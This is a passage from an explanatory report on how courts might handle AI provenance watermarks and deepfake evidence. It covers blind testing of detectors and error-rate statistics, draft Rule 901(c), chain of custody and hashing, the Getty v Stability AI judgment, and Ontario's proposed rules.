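Another question in the draft note is whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to the system. Granting access is difficult for text watermarks because anyone with the key can forge the mark. A court could let a defence expert examine the detector under an order not to disclose the key, but a leak would damage every other case that relied on that key.

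With a blind test, the provider wouldn't have to hand over the key. The defence could mix the disputed text with others whose origin it knew and ask the provider to check them all. This could expose a badly flawed detector but couldn't confirm a very low error rate. If the detector flagged none of 100 unmarked texts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Supporting a rate of one in 30,000 would take about 90,000 unmarked texts without a false alarm.

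The cryptographic proofs that Phan and colleagues describe could confirm that a provider had run the detector correctly, but someone could still have spoofed the watermark.

### The earliest copy and its custody

The committee has a separate working draft for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under it, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. A positive result from a watermark detector might well meet the first requirement.

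Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested facts that could support such a challenge, including missing metadata, a copy offered without the original file, and gaps in the record of who held the file. Missing metadata deserves very little weight if the file came from social media. The unexplained absence of the original is more suspicious when the party offering the copy should still have the original.

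The earliest copy is valuable because it has had the least time to lose its tag or acquire a false one. The investigator in the bakery case should save the downloaded file unchanged, compute its hash, and ask the platform for the original upload. Rule 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify a copy of digital data, usually by showing that its hash matches the original's. A match proves that the copy is identical to the original, but not that the original was genuine.

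Records of who held the file can also reduce q. If the app generated the picture at 14:02 and the platform received an identical file at 14:05, a forger would have had only three minutes to move a watermark. If the first surviving copy appeared six months later on an anonymous forum, almost anyone could have altered it.

A Texas case that Brinsa describes shows why the source of a file matters. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to someone's indictment in federal court. The government later had the case dismissed, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the material was AI-generated, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it.

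Courts may not need a new rule for deepfakes. In a talk summarised by the Starling Lab (2026), the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues that courts already have sufficient tools. In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded had seen a litigant challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. But Brinsa points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged.

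### Rulings and rules elsewhere

Courts appear to have decided few cases about hidden provenance tags. In testimony that U.S. Courts published for a January 2026 hearing, a witness reported finding no case in which a party tried to offer generative AI's conclusions as evidence without an expert.

The English High Court's judgment in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) considered pictures from Stability AI's image generator that contained imitations of the visible watermark Getty, a photo agency, puts on its pictures. On one group of images, the mark read "imaiges", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. These marks were not provenance tags, but Getty's trade mark claim depended partly on which version of the model had produced them.

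The court considered the versions separately because they had different training data and filters. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that some marked pictures from users could not be linked to a specific version. At least one came from a test version that Stability had changed substantially before release. Getty also had no example of a marked picture from the later versions. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) adds that the limited infringement the court found depended on both the model's version and how users had accessed it.

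A visible Getty watermark in a generated image could suggest what the model was trained on, but not which version of the model produced the image. A version number in signed metadata might have helped identify the version, if the metadata had survived.

In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reported on 3 November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had also drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases, and that the text was due that month.
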